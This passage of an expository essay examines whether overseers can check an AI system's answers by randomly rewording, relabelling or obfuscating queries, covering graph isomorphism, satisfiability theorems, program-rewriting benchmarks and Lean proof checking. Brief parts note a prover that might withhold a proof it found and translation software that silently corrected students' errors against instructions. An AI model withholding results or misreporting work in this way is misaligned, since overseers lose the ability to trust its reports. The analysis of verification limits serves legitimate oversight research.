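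The error rate also has to be measured with queries presented the way the user will present them. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. An overseer who put ten rewordings into one conversation could not rely on an error rate measured one question at a time.

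### Training on the rewrites

A developer could instead train the model on rewrites, so that they are no longer rare. This would help most directly with rarer wording. It would also help with harder problems if the model learned the extra skill they need, but it can't restore accuracy that came only from memorised answers.

Training on reworded problems has had mixed results so far. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause, made from 50 templates not used in the test. The model improved slightly on new problems with one added clause and got worse on problems with two. *RoParQ* (2025) describes a more successful attempt, with paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. After training on paraphrases, small models answered different wordings of a question about as consistently as much larger models did.

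The main difficulty is getting correct answers. Someone had to write each template by hand, and a template covers only one story. With paraphrases, the developer can reuse the original answer, but if 4 per cent of the paraphrases change the question, up to 4 per cent of the training examples will have the wrong answer. The developer also has to measure accuracy again after training, including on question types left out of training.

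Training for consistency can also make voting less useful. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording is perfectly consistent. Faghih and colleagues found that some rewordings correct a wrong answer, and a vote relies on those corrections. Training a model to repeat its original answer would remove them, so rewording could no longer reveal the model's errors.

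## Satisfiability and graph isomorphism: exact questions that still resist

Rewording an English question can change its answer. Some mathematical problems can be reworded without changing the answer, so we can use them to see how far perfect rewording goes. Graph isomorphism is one such problem. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs. If the points are numbered from 1 to n, shuffling the numbers gives a graph of the same shape. Two graphs are isomorphic if some shuffle turns one into the other, and the graph isomorphism problem is to decide whether two given graphs are isomorphic.

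To check a program's answer, a user can shuffle the labels of both graphs, which takes almost no work, and ask again. Shuffling never changes the right answer, so δ, the chance that rewording alters it, is zero.

### Shuffling four points

Four points have six possible lines between them, so they can form 2⁶ = 64 graphs. The path 1–2–3–4 and the star joining point 1 to the other three points both have three lines, but they are not isomorphic.

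There are 24 ways to shuffle four labels. Shuffling the path gives 12 different graphs, each produced by two shuffles, because reversing a path leaves it unchanged. Shuffling the star gives four graphs, each produced by six shuffles. In general, the number of different copies is n! (the number of shuffles) divided by the number of shuffles that leave the graph unchanged, and every copy is equally likely. The path-and-star question can therefore become any of 12 × 4 = 48 equally likely questions, out of 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible questions.

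If a program gets five of the 48 labelled versions of the path and star pair wrong, a vote over five shuffles fails only about 1 per cent of the time. If it gets all 48 wrong, it answers wrongly after every shuffle, even though it may be right on 98.8 per cent of all questions. A program could easily make this mistake by comparing only the number of lines. It would call the path and the star isomorphic under every labelling and still be right on 91 per cent of pairs.

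Larger graphs make the problem worse. With ten points, only about one random pair in ten million is isomorphic, so a program that always answers "no" is right about almost every random pair, but it is wrong about every isomorphic pair, however the user shuffles the labels. A vote over shuffles is guaranteed to work only if the program gives wrong answers on fewer than half of the copies of the user's pair. A user who knew only the program's overall error rate could be sure of this only if that rate were below about one in 190 trillion.

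In the example modulo 101, adding a random number could turn 30 into any other input, but shuffling can only turn a path into another path.

### The limit of a perfect paraphraser

A paraphraser that drew uniformly from all English questions with the same meaning as the original would have δ = 0 for every question, unlike any real paraphraser. It would do for English what shuffling does for graphs. But a vote over its rewordings would correct only errors that depend on the wording, not errors caused by false information about a bridge. The wordings of one question are also such a tiny share of English questions that a system's accuracy on them can't be inferred from its average accuracy.

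Graph isomorphism may have a better reduction that nobody has found. According to *On the Hardness of Graph Isomorphism*, it is one of the few problems of its type with neither a known fast algorithm nor a proof that it is as hard as satisfiability. But a reduction whose queries were uniformly random graphs would be a major discovery. A simple method that sorts points by their neighbours can tell apart all the points in almost every large random graph, so such a reduction would give a fast algorithm for every pair of graphs.

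### Scattered errors and systematic ones

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)" is satisfiable, because it is true when A and C are true and B is false. Renaming the variables, or swapping a variable with its negation throughout, doesn't change the answer.

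In *Recovery Reductions in the Random Noise Model via Group Theory*, Nareddy and Mishra (2025) show how relabelling formulas can correct errors in a table of satisfiability answers. Suppose the table has the right answer for every formula until 49 per cent of its entries, chosen at random, are corrupted. With overwhelming probability over that choice, one fast procedure recovers the right answer for every formula. If a formula has many relabelled copies, more than half of those the procedure checks almost certainly have correct entries, so a majority vote works. If a formula has few copies, it must be very symmetrical, and the procedure solves it directly, because checking one possible solution also settles many others.

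The same method works for many other problems, including whether a graph contains a clique (a set of points all joined to one another) of a given size, but it requires the errors to be scattered at random. Suppose the question is whether a graph of 20 points contains a clique of 10. A program that always answers "no" is wrong on only about five random graphs in a billion. But every relabelled copy of a graph with such a clique also has one, so the program is wrong on all the copies and relabelling never helps.

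### What a reduction for satisfiability would imply

Relabelling is only one kind of query. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved a theorem about a much larger class of reductions.

NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Satisfiability is in NP because a choice of true and false values that satisfies the formula is such a proof. It is also NP-complete, meaning that a fast program can translate any NP problem into a satisfiability problem. Questions in NP have the form "Is there a y such that…?", where y is the short proof. The polynomial hierarchy extends this form. Its second level includes questions such as "Is there a y such that, for every z, …?", and each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". If the hierarchy collapsed to its third level, every question in it could be restated using at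 most three of these phrases.

Most theorists believe that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, though nobody has proved it. If a claim would imply a collapse, they therefore treat that as strong evidence against the claim. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) uses this reasoning about certain reductions to machine learning problems.

Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that if any NP-complete problem has a non-adaptive random self-reduction, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. In a non-adaptive reduction, the user fixes all the queries before seeing any answers, as in the reductions for 7x mod 101 and the permanent. The number of queries may grow polynomially with the length of the question, and the reduction may fail for a quarter of its random draws. The queries don't have to be uniform, but each query's distribution may depend only on the length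 of the original question. Earlier results covered only reductions with one query or with two uniform queries.

The proof shows that such a reduction would provide short proofs that formulas are unsatisfiable, whereas the obvious way to prove this is to check all 2ⁿ settings of the n variables. Suppose an untrustworthy expert with unlimited computing power wants to convince a checker that a formula is unsatisfiable. The checker runs the reduction many times with fresh randomness and sends the expert all the resulting queries, which are themselves formulas. The expert must answer every query and back each "yes" with a setting of the variables that satisfies it, so the expert can lie only by saying "no" to a satisfiable query.

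To catch such lies, the checker needs to know what share of the queries should be satisfiable. This share depends only on the formula's length, because the queries' distribution does, so someone could write it down once for each length.

Suppose the reduction makes ten queries and the checker runs it 9,000 times. If 30 per cent of first queries are satisfiable on average, about 2,700 of the 9,000 should be. The checker rejects the expert's claim unless the expert proves that more than 2,100 are satisfiable. It applies the same test to the other nine query positions and also requires every run to return "unsatisfiable".

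If the original formula is satisfiable, honest answers would reveal it in nearly every run, so a cheating expert has to lie at least once in each of the 9,000 runs. Each run has ten positions, so at least 900 of those lies must fall on the same position. To tell 900 lies there and still prove more than 2,100 queries satisfiable, the expert needs more than 3,000 satisfiable queries at that position, where only 2,700 are expected. The chance of that is below one in 400 million.

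Known results turn this exchange into an ordinary short proof that a fast program can check, given a fixed piece of advice for each input length. Chee Yap showed in 1983 that if all unsatisfiable formulas had such proofs, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level.

### Queries that depend on the question

Feigenbaum and Fortnow's proof needs each query's distribution to be exactly the same for all questions of the same length. But a reduction can be useful without this property, as long as C, the factor by which a query's probability may exceed its usual value, stays small. *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) extended the theorem to all non-adaptive reductions that can repair any program with a small enough average error rate, no matter how the queries depend on the question.

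The share of satisfiable queries can differ from formula to formula, so the checker has to estimate it. The checker hides a real query at a random position among many uniformly random formulas, whose satisfiable share is known, and asks the expert about all of them. The expert can lie about only a few without being caught. If the real query is at most C times as likely as it would be under the uniform distribution, the expert can't single it out and will probably answer it truthfully.

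Queries that are more than C times as likely as under uniform sampling can't be hidden this way, but they make up at most 1/C of all formulas, because otherwise their probabilities would add up to more than 1. A valid reduction has to work with any program that is right on nearly all formulas, including one that always answers "no" to these queries, so the checker can fill in "no" for them. The rest of the proof deals with how the checker recognises them.

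Bogdanov and Trevisan's theorem holds for every distribution that a fast program can sample, so it applies to cryptography. Cryptographers would like encryption that is secure as long as NP-complete problems are hard in the worst case. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi designed a scheme for which finding a method that breaks every key is as hard as satisfiability, but Abraham Lempel showed how to break it for most keys. The theorem implies that no non-adaptive reduction can base security for typical keys on an NP-complete problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

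### What the theorems leave open

Adaptive reductions, which choose later queries after seeing earlier answers, have mostly not been ruled out. Feigenbaum and Fortnow ruled out only those whose number of rounds grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length. One early lie can change all the later queries in that run, so the number of runs a cheating expert can spoil unnoticed roughly doubles with each round.

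Adaptive queries can do things that fixed ones can't. Suppose the questions are the numbers from 1 to a million, and the right answer is "yes" for every number from some unknown s upwards. A user can ask about the middle number, then the middle of the half that must contain s, and so on. After 20 queries the user knows s, and so the answer to every question. Twenty evenly spaced queries fixed in advance would only narrow s to a range of about 48,000 numbers. In *The Power of Adaptiveness and Additional Queries in Random-Self-Reductions*, Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues use this idea to construct a problem in NP that has an adaptive reduction but no non-adaptive one, under an assumption about the limits of randomised algorithms.

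The search counts as a random self-reduction under their definition because its queries don't depend on the user's question. But it gives little protection against errors, because the first query is always the same, and a program that answers it incorrectly misleads every user.

Watson (2010), in *Relativized Worlds Without Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP*, noted that there was still no comparable evidence against adaptive reductions for NP. He did prove that relativizing arguments can't establish such reductions. Relativizing arguments, which include most known arguments in complexity theory, remain valid if every program gets access to the same extra source of answers.

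A reduction could also examine the code of the program it relies on, or work only with fast programs. The theorems cover only reductions that treat the program as a black box and work for any pattern of errors, even one that no fast program could produce. Goldberg and colleagues describe a 2018 result by Hirahara on time-limited Kolmogorov complexity as the first step in a line of work on reductions that are not black-box. Whether the worst-case hardness of NP implies hardness on average is still open.

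The theorems also don't rule out reductions for problems that aren't NP-complete. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists several problems for which researchers have connected the worst case to the average case, including the discrete logarithm and certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points). Impagliazzo points out in *Relativized Separations of Worst-Case and Average-Case Complexities for NP* that a reduction for such a problem may be a sign that it is easy even in the worst case, rather than hard on average.

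### Turning logic into polynomials

The proof also relies on the queries being in NP, since the expert has to prove every "yes". A user can avoid the theorem by sending queries about a harder problem, which for satisfiability can be counting the ways to satisfy a formula. If true is 1 and false is 0, then "not A" becomes 1 − a, "A and B" becomes ab, and "A or B" becomes a + b − ab. The formula "(A or B) and (not A or B)" becomes (a + b − ab)(1 − a + ab). This polynomial equals 1 when B is true and 0 when B is false, so its values over the four possible cases add up to 2. That sum is the number of ways to satisfy the formula, so the formula is satisfiable if the sum isn't zero.

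In 1979, Leslie Valiant showed how to turn counting such solutions into calculating the permanent of a matrix. The user can then randomise the matrix as before, working modulo several primes and combining the remainders to recover the exact count. All these steps are fast, and the user can choose all the queries in advance.

The system now has to be right about most random permanents, which is probably much harder than being right about most formulas, because it has to count the solutions exactly instead of deciding whether there is at least one. By a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, a fast program for the permanent would give fast algorithms for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, not only those in NP. Being right about most formulas doesn't provide this ability.

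Impagliazzo explains why the known methods need counting. The methods that work for whole classes of problems act like an error-correcting code, in which changing one answer in the original table must change a large share of the encoded answers. In a list of a thousand random yes/no answers, changing any one answer always changes whether the number of yeses is odd, but almost never changes whether there is at least one yes. The polynomial hierarchy is built from questions of the form "is there" and "for every", which are not sensitive enough for such a code.

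Donald Beaver and Feigenbaum found a translation that works for every yes/no function by extending the function's table of answers to a polynomial. The exclusive or of x and y, for example, becomes x + y − 2xy, which gives the usual answers for 0 and 1 but also has a value for other numbers. At x = 7 and y = 40, it equals 47 − 560 = −513, or 93 modulo 101. For inputs of n binary digits, the polynomial has degree at most n, so n + 1 queries on a random line are enough to recover any answer.

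Each value of this polynomial is a weighted sum over all 2ⁿ entries of the table. For some classes of problems, calculating that sum is no harder than the original problem. One such class is PSPACE, the problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The program can read the entries one at a time, reusing its memory and keeping a running total. The user can therefore translate each query about the polynomial back into a query about the original problem. In this way, Feigenbaum and Fortnow showed that the hardest problems in PSPACE do have random self-reductions.

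### What this means for English

English can express NP-complete problems, such as "Can these guests sit at five tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with?" for a guest list of any length. This doesn't rule out a random self-reduction for English questions, because the hardest problems in PSPACE include satisfiability as a special case and still have random self-reductions. English can state those problems too, along with questions about permanents.

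The theorems do restrict what a reduction for English could look like. Suppose a reduction answers the seating question, fixes all its queries in advance and treats the system as a black box. Unless the hierarchy collapses, its queries can't all be yes/no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs, so it can't work by turning a seating plan into random seating plans or random puzzles with checkable solutions. Some queries would have to be of a harder type, and a developer who had measured the system's accuracy only on seating plans wouldn't know how often it got those right.

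Beaver and Feigenbaum's translation also applies to English if someone fixes a right answer for every string, including gibberish. At seven binary digits per character, a 100-character question takes 700 digits. A user working modulo the prime 709 could recover the answer from 701 queries, each a list of 700 random numbers. The user could write each query in English, in about 3,000 characters, by listing the numbers and asking for the corresponding weighted sum.

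This would be exact, and no single query would reveal anything about the original question except its length. But the right answer to each query would combine the right answers to as many as 2⁷⁰⁰ strings. Nobody knows how to calculate such a sum, and a system that answers most English questions correctly couldn't either.

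## Program code and formal proofs: exact meaning without free randomisation

A program has an exact meaning because the rules of its language determine what it does on every input. A user might ask an AI system what a program outputs on a given input, whether the program is correct, or whether a formal statement about it has a proof. These questions differ in how far a user can randomise them, and the question about proofs may not need randomising.

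### What a program outputs

Suppose a user shows an AI system some code and asks for its output on x = 30. If the code computes 7x mod 101, the user can instead pick a random r, ask for the outputs at x + r and r, and subtract. This reduction does not depend on the text of the code. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) defines random self-reducibility as a property of functions, so a program that multiplies x by 7 and one that adds seven copies of x have the same reduction.

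Both queries contain the same code, so if the system reads the 7 as an 8, the reduction can't correct the error, just as it couldn't repair the program that computed 8x.

Errors of this type seem to be common. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked 14 language models to predict what short Python functions return. For 684 functions, they also changed the original input in ten ways. GPT-5.2 was right on 79.6 per cent of the changed inputs, but it was right every time on only 56 per cent of the functions. If its errors had fallen at random, that figure would have been about 10 per cent. The errors clustered in the other 44 per cent, where it was wrong more than 40 per cent of the time on average. Even if those functions had the right algebra, a two-query reduction would not be guaranteed to work on them, because it needs an error rate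 below 25 per cent.

Changing an input can also make a program crash. GPT-5.2 predicted the right error message or type in only 15 per cent of such cases with the benchmark's usual prompt, and in 81 per cent when the prompt mentioned errors.

### Whether a program is correct

"Is this program correct?" has an exact meaning once someone has specified the right output for every input. If the specification is itself a program, "correct" means equivalent to it, so that both programs give the same output on every input. "Is it safe?" has an exact meaning if someone defines safety, for example as never writing outside the program's own memory.

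No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. For any program T, there is a second program that runs T, ignores the result and returns 0. T stops if and only if this second program is equivalent to one that just returns 0. An algorithm that decided equivalence would therefore also decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in 1951 to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. People can still settle particular cases, and most useful programs are far easier to analyse than the worst ones.

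Undecidability alone doesn't rule out a random self-reduction. Suppose each question is a string of letters, and the answer for a string of length n is whether the nth program in a list of all programs stops. No algorithm can answer every such question, but the answer depends only on the string's length, so a user can ask about a random string of the same length instead.

A perfect paraphraser for programs would always stop and replace any program with a random equivalent program of the same length. Anyone could use it to decide whether two programs of equal length are equivalent, by running it on both with every possible sequence of coin tosses and comparing the two lists of outputs. The lists would be identical if the programs were equivalent and would have nothing in common otherwise. Program equivalence is undecidable, so no such paraphraser can exist, and every real method for rewriting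 code misses some equivalent programs.

### Rewriting a short function

Here is a short Python function:

```
def f(a, b):
    s = a + b
    d = a - b
    return s * d
```

The function f returns (a + b)(a − b), which equals a² − b². For example, f(7, 3) is 10 × 4 = 40, or 49 − 9. Before asking whether the function returns a² − b², a user can rename its four variables and swap the two middle lines, since neither line uses the other's result. With 1,000 names to choose from, this gives about two trillion versions. The right answer is the same for all of them, so δ is zero, as it is for relabelled graphs.

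All two trillion versions add the inputs, subtract them and multiply the results. None is `return a*a - b*b`, which gives the same result for whole numbers. If a system fails because it expands (a + b)(a − b) wrongly, it may well fail on every version. The user could add a rule that replaces the product with the difference of squares, but that would produce only some of the other equivalent programs. No finite list of behaviour-preserving rules can connect every pair of equivalent programs.

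Even simple rewrites are exact only under stated conditions. If a and b are the floating-point numbers 100,000,001 and 100,000,000, f returns 200,000,001, but `a*a - b*b` returns 200,000,000 because Python rounds `a*a`. If a is a number and b is text, f crashes whichever middle line comes first, but the error message depends on the order. So the user has to state which inputs are allowed and whether error messages count as behaviour.

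Professional tools make mistakes of this kind. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, collected 226 cases in which the automatic restructuring commands of three Java editors broke a program. In 185 cases the new program didn't compile, which a user would notice, but in the other 41 it ran and behaved differently. One editor moved the expression x[0], the first item of a list, out of a branch that never ran and into the arguments of a function call. Java evaluates arguments before running the function, so a program that had printed "ok" crashed because the list was empty.

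### How rewrites change models' answers

In 2025 and 2026, several teams measured how much language models are affected by program rewrites that preserve behaviour. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,279 questions from two benchmarks. When the models had to predict a program's output without reasoning step by step, renaming the variables and functions lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average. Rewriting conditions in a roundabout form lowered it by 1.6 points, adding code that has no effect by 6.5, and all three together by 14.0.

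Renaming lowered accuracy more where the names had been informative, by 8.2 points on the benchmark whose functions have descriptive names and by 2.4 points on the one where every function is named f. Adding false comments lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, although Python ignores comments.

Spiess and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models. They restructured programs by swapping operands, swapping branches, exchanging "for" and "while" loops, and inserting code that never runs. Separately, they replaced each program's names with common but irrelevant ones from 50 large Python projects. They ran every new version to confirm that its output on the original input hadn't changed. The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of outputs each predicted correctly.

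| Model | Original code | Restructured | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6 | 57.9 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B (distilled) | 62.6 | 60.3 | 61.5 |

The rewrites may not have directly caused GPT-5.2's drop. Its score also fell from 99.1 to 76.2 per cent when Spiess and colleagues kept the programs and inputs the same but changed the prompt to mention types and errors. The model may have seen the benchmark in training and recognised it only in its usual form, though the figures don't prove this. Gemini 3 Pro did much better, but restructuring still raised its error rate from 0.8 to 4.2 per cent.

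Obfuscation, which makes code hard to read without changing what it does, also lowers language models' accuracy. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) renamed variables in Java programs, inserted dead code, scrambled the control flow and hid function calls behind other calls. They asked four open models whether 3,300 claims about the programs' outputs were true. Accuracy fell by 5.7 to 12.5 percentage points. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so Qwen2.5-7B's drop from 76 to 64 per cent removed nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

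One of their examples suggests why names matter. Given a function called `binomialCoefficient`, a model gave the value from the textbook formula. After the code was obfuscated, the model worked through it line by line, including the pointless branches. Both answers were correct. In *HEJ-Robust* (2026), which tested mostly older models on repairing faulty programs, renaming local variables cut success rates by 50 to 57 per cent.

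Some models are much better at judging whether a rewrite is safe. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) made one to five small changes to beginners' Python programs and asked five models whether each result was equivalent to the original. Qwen3-235B was right on 99.7 per cent of 4,500 pairs. GPT-4.1 nano recognised only 11.6 per cent of the equivalent pairs, because it judged almost every pair to be different. The models were far worse at listing the changes in order, and none did so for more than 1.11 per cent of pairs with five changes. This matters little here, because a reduction needs only the verdict on equivalence. But the researchers confirmed each verdict only by running tests, which can miss a difference on an untested input.

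GPT-5.4 detected 93.8 per cent of the editor bugs that Gheyi and colleagues collected, and its verdicts stayed largely the same when they rewrote the programs without changing what the programs did. All 226 cases contained a bug, so the detection rate doesn't measure false alarms.

As with reworded mathematics problems, a user who votes over rewritten programs has to know the system's error rate on rewritten programs.

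### The ideal randomisers that cryptography offers

Cryptographers have defined much stronger ways of rewriting programs. They usually work with circuits, networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates that take a fixed number of binary digits. Anyone can check whether two circuits are equivalent by trying every input, so Rice's theorem does not apply, but the check takes 2ⁿ trials for n digits.

The strongest goal is virtual black-box obfuscation, whose output would reveal nothing about a circuit except what one could learn by running it. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) notes that researchers have proved this impossible in general, and describes the weaker goal that replaced it, indistinguishability obfuscation. The formal definition, as *Indistinguishability Obfuscation of Null Quantum Circuits and Applications* (2021)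 gives it, has two conditions:

- The new circuit gives the same output as the original on every input.
- If two circuits of the same size are equivalent, no efficient method can tell the obfuscated version of one from the obfuscated version of the other.

An inefficient way to achieve this is to list all circuits of the same size in alphabetical order and output the first one equivalent to the original. This procedure returns the same circuit for any two equivalent circuits of equal size. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve the goal efficiently, assuming that several well-studied mathematical problems are hard.

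Suppose an overseer obfuscates a circuit before asking an AI system whether it is correct. The system must then have almost the same chance of being right for every equivalent circuit of that size, because otherwise it could be used to tell the obfuscated versions apart. Obfuscation therefore removes errors that depend on how the programmer wrote the circuit, but it also removes any benefit the system would get from clear code.

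Perfectly rewording a circuit can hide the flaw an overseer is looking for and make the question unanswerable. Suppose a circuit has a backdoor that opens when a scrambled form of the input equals a stored value, which only one input produces. If the scrambling is easy to compute and hard to reverse, nobody can find that secret input, but anyone who reads the plain circuit can see the suspicious comparison. Elette Boyle, Kai-Min Chung and Rafael Pass proved in 2014 that any efficient method for distinguishing the obfuscated versions of two circuits that differ on only a few inputs could be used to find an input on which they differ. Since nobody can find the secret input, no efficient system could distinguish the obfuscated backdoored circuit from an obfuscated honest one.

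Randomised encodings hide even more. A randomised encoding of f(x) is a random-looking message that reveals f(x) but nothing else about x. For example, suppose f adds three numbers modulo 101, and the numbers are 30, 50 and 40. The user draws r = 77 and s = 12 at random and publishes 30 + r, 50 + s and 40 − r − s, which are 6, 62 and 52 modulo 101. These add up to 120, which is 19 modulo 101, the correct sum. Any other three numbers that add up to 19 modulo 101 would have produced this message with the same probability.

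The distribution of the message depends only on the answer, so questions with the same answer look alike to the system. It can't fail on one particular question and succeed on the others with the same answer. With yes/no questions, it could still fail on every question whose answer is no, which would hardly affect its average accuracy if such questions were rare.

To build the encoding, however, the user needs an explicit procedure for computing f. Andrew Yao's garbled circuits, the best-known general method, replace each gate with a small table of encrypted values, so building the encoding takes at least as much work as running the circuit, which the user could do without the AI. No general procedure exists for answering "Is this program correct?"

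Neither type of output resembles the code in a training set. The known obfuscation methods produce long lists of random-looking numbers, with instructions for combining them. A basic garbled version of a circuit with a million gates takes at least 64 megabytes. Rong and colleagues' models lost accuracy on Java that still had readable loops and arithmetic. Nobody has measured a language model's average accuracy on cryptographically obfuscated code, so a user couldn't start from a known error rate.

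### Checking a proof instead of trusting an answer

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs. In Lean, one of the most widely used, a user writes a statement in a formal language, and a small trusted program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. If an AI system claims that a statement is provable, a user can ask it for the proof.

The user then needs no bound on the system's error rate and can keep asking until Lean accepts a proof, as with proposed discrete logarithms. The worst the system can do is fail to produce a proof. The user still has to check that the proof adds no assumptions and doesn't contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

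This method can also settle some questions about whether a program is correct. The claim that f(a, b) = a² − b² for all whole numbers a and b is a formal statement, and Lean's standard tools prove it in one line. Proofs about larger programs can be very long, but checking them is still mechanical.

If a statement is false, the user can ask for a proof of its negation. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that in any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic, some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof. The user learns very little from a failed search, because the statement may be unprovable, the proof may be too hard for the prover to find, or the prover may have found a proof and withheld it.

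Combining the statement with random ones wouldn't fill this gap, because the truth of a combination depends only on the truth of its parts, but its provability doesn't depend only on theirs. If G has neither a proof nor a disproof, then "exactly one of G and not-G is true" has a proof, but "exactly one of G and G is true" does not. The parts are unprovable in both cases, so no recovery rule could work from the answers about provability.

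### Translating English into Lean

Lean checks the statement it receives, which may not be the one the user had in mind. Suppose a translator describes the inputs of f as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtracting 7 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0. The statement f(a, b) = a² − b² is still provable, but Lean's version of f(3, 7) is 0, while the Python function returns −40.

Researchers call a translation faithful if it expresses the same claim as the original. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured faithfulness for translations of 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning Lean could read it, and two language models from different companies each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. In a random sample of 59 cases, the result matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers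 54 times.

An agent built on GPT-5.2, with search tools and access to Lean's error messages, produced translations that compiled for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but only 57.7 per cent passed the test. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 rejected translations were wrong, or 24 per cent of all the statements. Access to the error messages raised the share that compiled by 49 points on average, but 22 of those points came from translations that the judges rejected.

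In one of the mistranslated statements, a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The book assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the conditions but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false.

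Newer models make fewer visible errors. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra wrote translations that compiled for 94.3 per cent of the statements, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 96.0 per cent. GPT-5.2, acting as the only judge, rejected 54 of these translations. Two language models then reviewed the rejections and attributed only four to translation errors and most of the others to errors by the judge. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the overall error rate is unknown. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training.

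A judge's rejections become less reliable as translators improve. Suppose it rejects 10 per cent of faithful translations and accepts 10 per cent of unfaithful ones. If 30 per cent of the translations are unfaithful, 79 per cent of its rejections are correct, but if 1 per cent are unfaithful, only 8 per cent of its rejections are correct.

The judge in *FaithSieve* (2026) follows a checklist, separately scoring whether a translation keeps the same objects, the direction of each implication, the order of "for every" and "there is", and the roles of assumptions and conclusions. Published benchmarks also contain errors. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some formal statements in a standard test set left out part of the problem, added a helpful assumption or covered only non-negative numbers.

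Lean can check that two translations are equivalent if someone writes a proof that each implies the other. Any two theorems imply each other trivially, since one can prove the second and ignore the first, so Zhang and colleagues required each proof to use the statement it started from. They established equivalence for 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations and left the other 70 undecided, but even equivalent translations can share the same mistake.

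The average error rate can also hide where the errors fall. *LeanSide* (2026) describes software that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. The overall rate is 3.5 per cent, but the software was about ten times as likely to misrepresent an incorrect step as a correct one. In twelve cases, a step containing a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, did not compile in Lean, and the software corrected it despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

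The same thing can happen to a whole proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof incorrectly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean's check confirmed the theorem but did not reveal the error in the original proof.

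Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the English and Lean versions of OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In one place, the English paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives and the Lean version uses five. In another, the two versions prove different bounds by different methods. They don't claim that the English proof is wrong. If the Lean statement of the main theorem is faithful, readers can rely on Lean for that theorem, but not for the paper's intermediate results.

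They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs stop. This claim concerns all possible texts and doesn't rule out accurate translation of ordinary ones, but even short, ordinary sentences require judgement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the theorem "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A literal translation is false because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum. The paper counts the version that adds "non-empty" as faithful and the literal one as an error. In its pilot study, 19 per cent of a leading translator's versions of graduate-level statements changed the meaning in some way.

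A translation into Lean is therefore another paraphrase, with its own δ. If the translation changes the claim, a valid proof proves something else, and checking the proof in Lean would not reveal the change. To test the translation inside Lean, the user would need to compare it with a formal version of the English sentence, which is what the translator was supposed to produce.
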